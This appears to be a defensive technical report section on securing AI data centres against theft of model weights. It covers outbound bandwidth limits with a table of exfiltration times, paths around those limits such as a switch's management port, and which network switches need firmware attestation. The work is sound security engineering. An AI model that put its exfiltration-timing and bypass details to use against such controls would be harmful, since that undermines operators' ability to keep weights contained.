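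The limit works because weights are much larger than most of a model's useful output. If the weights take up W bytes and the outbound limit is R bits per second, copying them takes at least

T = 8W / R

The table assumes 2 bytes per parameter and a thief who can use the whole limit.

| Outbound limit | 70 billion parameters (140 GB) | 1 trillion parameters (2 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| None, one 800 Gb/s card | 1.4 seconds | 20 seconds |
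| 1 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 31 hours | 18.5 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 13 days | 185 days |

A thief who compresses the weights to 4 bits per parameter needs a quarter of the time to steal them. At 1 megabit per second, the enclave can still send about 31,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. That may be enough for a research team, but not for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's reasoning text before its answers leave the enclave. They list as an open question whether training across several sites becomes impractical, since larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

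Here the device at the boundary enforces the guarantee that weights do not leave. End-to-end encryption doesn't help, because the thief may control an endpoint that already has the weights in plaintext. It can even get in the way, since nobody can recognise stolen weights after the thief has encrypted them. The device can still enforce the traffic limit, because it can count bytes without a key.

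Counting bytes is also easier than inspecting content at high network speeds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the throughput of AI systems.

If the limit is a software setting on an ordinary switch, anyone who takes over the switch can remove it, and attestation may not detect this if it happens after boot. A link whose hardware can't exceed 10 megabits per second has no such setting to remove. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a hardware-enforced limit, which leaves less firmware to check, but someone still has to verify that the hardware works as claimed.

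The limit also has to cover every path out of the enclave, including the separate management port that most switches have. A compromised server could send weights to a malicious switch inside the enclave, which could forward them through its management port, bypassing the limit. The operator can prevent this by keeping the whole management network behind the same boundary. Otherwise, keeping the weights inside the enclave depends on every switch in it.

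### Who argues for what

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium and Google both design their encryption so that nobody has to trust the switches. This approach is strong for protecting data in transit, which is their main concern, but it doesn't cover an operator who needs a switch to contain a compromised endpoint.

Fedorkow and colleagues want operators to be able to verify every router, switch and firewall. Two of the three work for companies that make such equipment, but the document also went through the IETF's public review. Their reasons include finding counterfeit devices and outdated software, which is still useful when traffic is encrypted. They don't claim that attestation is necessary to keep encrypted content secret.

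Cisco's white paper focuses on attesting servers, CPUs and GPUs. It also describes Hypershield, a Cisco product that lets workloads communicate only after they pass attestation. The endpoints provide the evidence, and Cisco's products enforce the decision. Cisco acknowledges that relying on vendors' attestation services concentrates trust in those vendors.

Akamai's *Zero Trust Switching* argues for enforcing security rules in switches, because sending AI traffic through a central firewall would slow it down. Akamai sells the software for this, which runs on HPE Aruba switches with built-in AMD processors. An operator who follows this advice relies on the switches for security, and so has a reason to attest them. Enforcing the same rules on the servers' network cards would remove that reason, provided the operator trusts the cards.

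Rambus, writing in Semiconductor Engineering, recommends using MACsec, IPsec and Ultra Ethernet's security layer together, and sells designs for all three. Adding MACsec to traffic that the endpoints have already encrypted does protect the cables better, because it hides the IP addresses from anyone who taps a cable and stops a device spliced into the cable from inserting packets. The switches hold the MACsec keys, but removing that layer leaves the endpoints' encryption in place, so the switches still don't have to be trusted with the content.

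In their draft guidance for high-security AI data centres, which was open for comment until September 25, 2026, Guo and Tomlinson recommend combining zero trust, which assumes that some components will be compromised, with security hardware that verifies software before it runs. They count tampered firmware among the most significant threats and suggest rate-limited gateways for some high-security sites. They don't specify how to divide effort between switches and endpoints.

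Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in weight enclaves to encrypt all traffic between chips, and they want buyers to demand attestation from accelerator makers. For links between sites, they require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. If each device independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. Operators could also enforce outbound limits with two devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't remove the limit. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their contributions don't imply endorsement.

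### The work of attesting every switch

A cluster with 10,000 network cards has about 780 switches in its scale-out network. If the operator already attests the cards, the switches add only about 8% more devices. Checking every switch once an hour means about 13 checks per minute, which software can do. The number of switches is therefore not the main difficulty.

Deciding which values to accept takes more work. An operator running three firmware versions on each of four switch models needs 12 sets of reference values, and more at each update. Early boot code should give one known result per version. Later measurements can cover thousands of files, and the verifier has to reconstruct the expected result from a log.

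False alarms add to the burden. Hourly checks on 780 switches make 18,720 checks a day. If one check in a thousand fails for a harmless reason, such as an approved change that nobody recorded, staff have about 19 false alarms to investigate each day. They may start to ignore alarms and could then miss a real attack.

Some switches already support attestation. NVIDIA (2025) lists TPM and SPDM (a protocol through which a component reports its identity and firmware) in its manual for NVLink switches, and its manual for InfiniBand switches lists TPM attestation. Buyers still need to know which parts of a switch the measurements cover, especially whether they include the forwarding chip's firmware.

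Encryption adds overhead, but many network cards already include the hardware for it, and a single deployment protects content from every switch on the path. An operator concerned only with secrecy and integrity would usually gain more from reviewing the cards and the key service than from reviewing switch firmware, because a flaw in the cards or the key service exposes plaintext or keys.

### Attesting only the switches with a security duty

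Operators can attest only the switches that a guarantee depends on, rather than all or none of them. NVIDIA's *GPU and Switch Attestation* takes this approach for Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, in which the NVLink switches carry plaintext. Confident Security's library can use NVIDIA's remote service to check evidence from the same switches.

The table applies the idea to the 10,000-card cluster. It assumes eight cards per server, two switches at the boundary, and 48-port switches for the management network, which connects the 1,250 servers and 780 switches.

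| Duty | Switches to attest | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None: they carry only ciphertext for one tenant | None | 0 |
| Limit how much data leaves | Those at the boundary | 2 |
| Keep servers away from management controllers | Those of the management network | At least 43 |
| Keep tenants apart | Leaf switches | 313 |
| Decrypt and add up gradients | Those in the summing tree | 324 |
| Decrypt traffic on every cable, with MACsec alone | All in the scale-out network | About 780 |

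A cluster with one tenant, end-to-end encryption and an outbound limit would have only about 45 switches to attest, so the operator can review their firmware more closely and check them more often. Most of the reduction in switches to attest disappears if the leaf switches have to separate tenants, so moving tenant separation to the network cards is worth considering.

Attestation is most useful if a switch can't enter service until it passes. The operator can withhold MACsec keys, or keep a boundary port off, until the verifier accepts the switch's report. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that neighbouring switches could also check each other, using the login protocol that already runs before MACsec. Each switch would then need a copy of the reference values and a policy for evaluating its neighbours.

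These switches also need physical protection. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit switch, the verifier may be unable to tell the two switches apart. Locked racks and inspections are much easier to provide for 45 switches than for 780.

The operator has to keep the list of duties up to date. For example, a technician might add a rule to an ordinary switch to block a faulty server, and other staff might later rely on that rule for security. The switch would then have a security duty even though nobody had checked its firmware.
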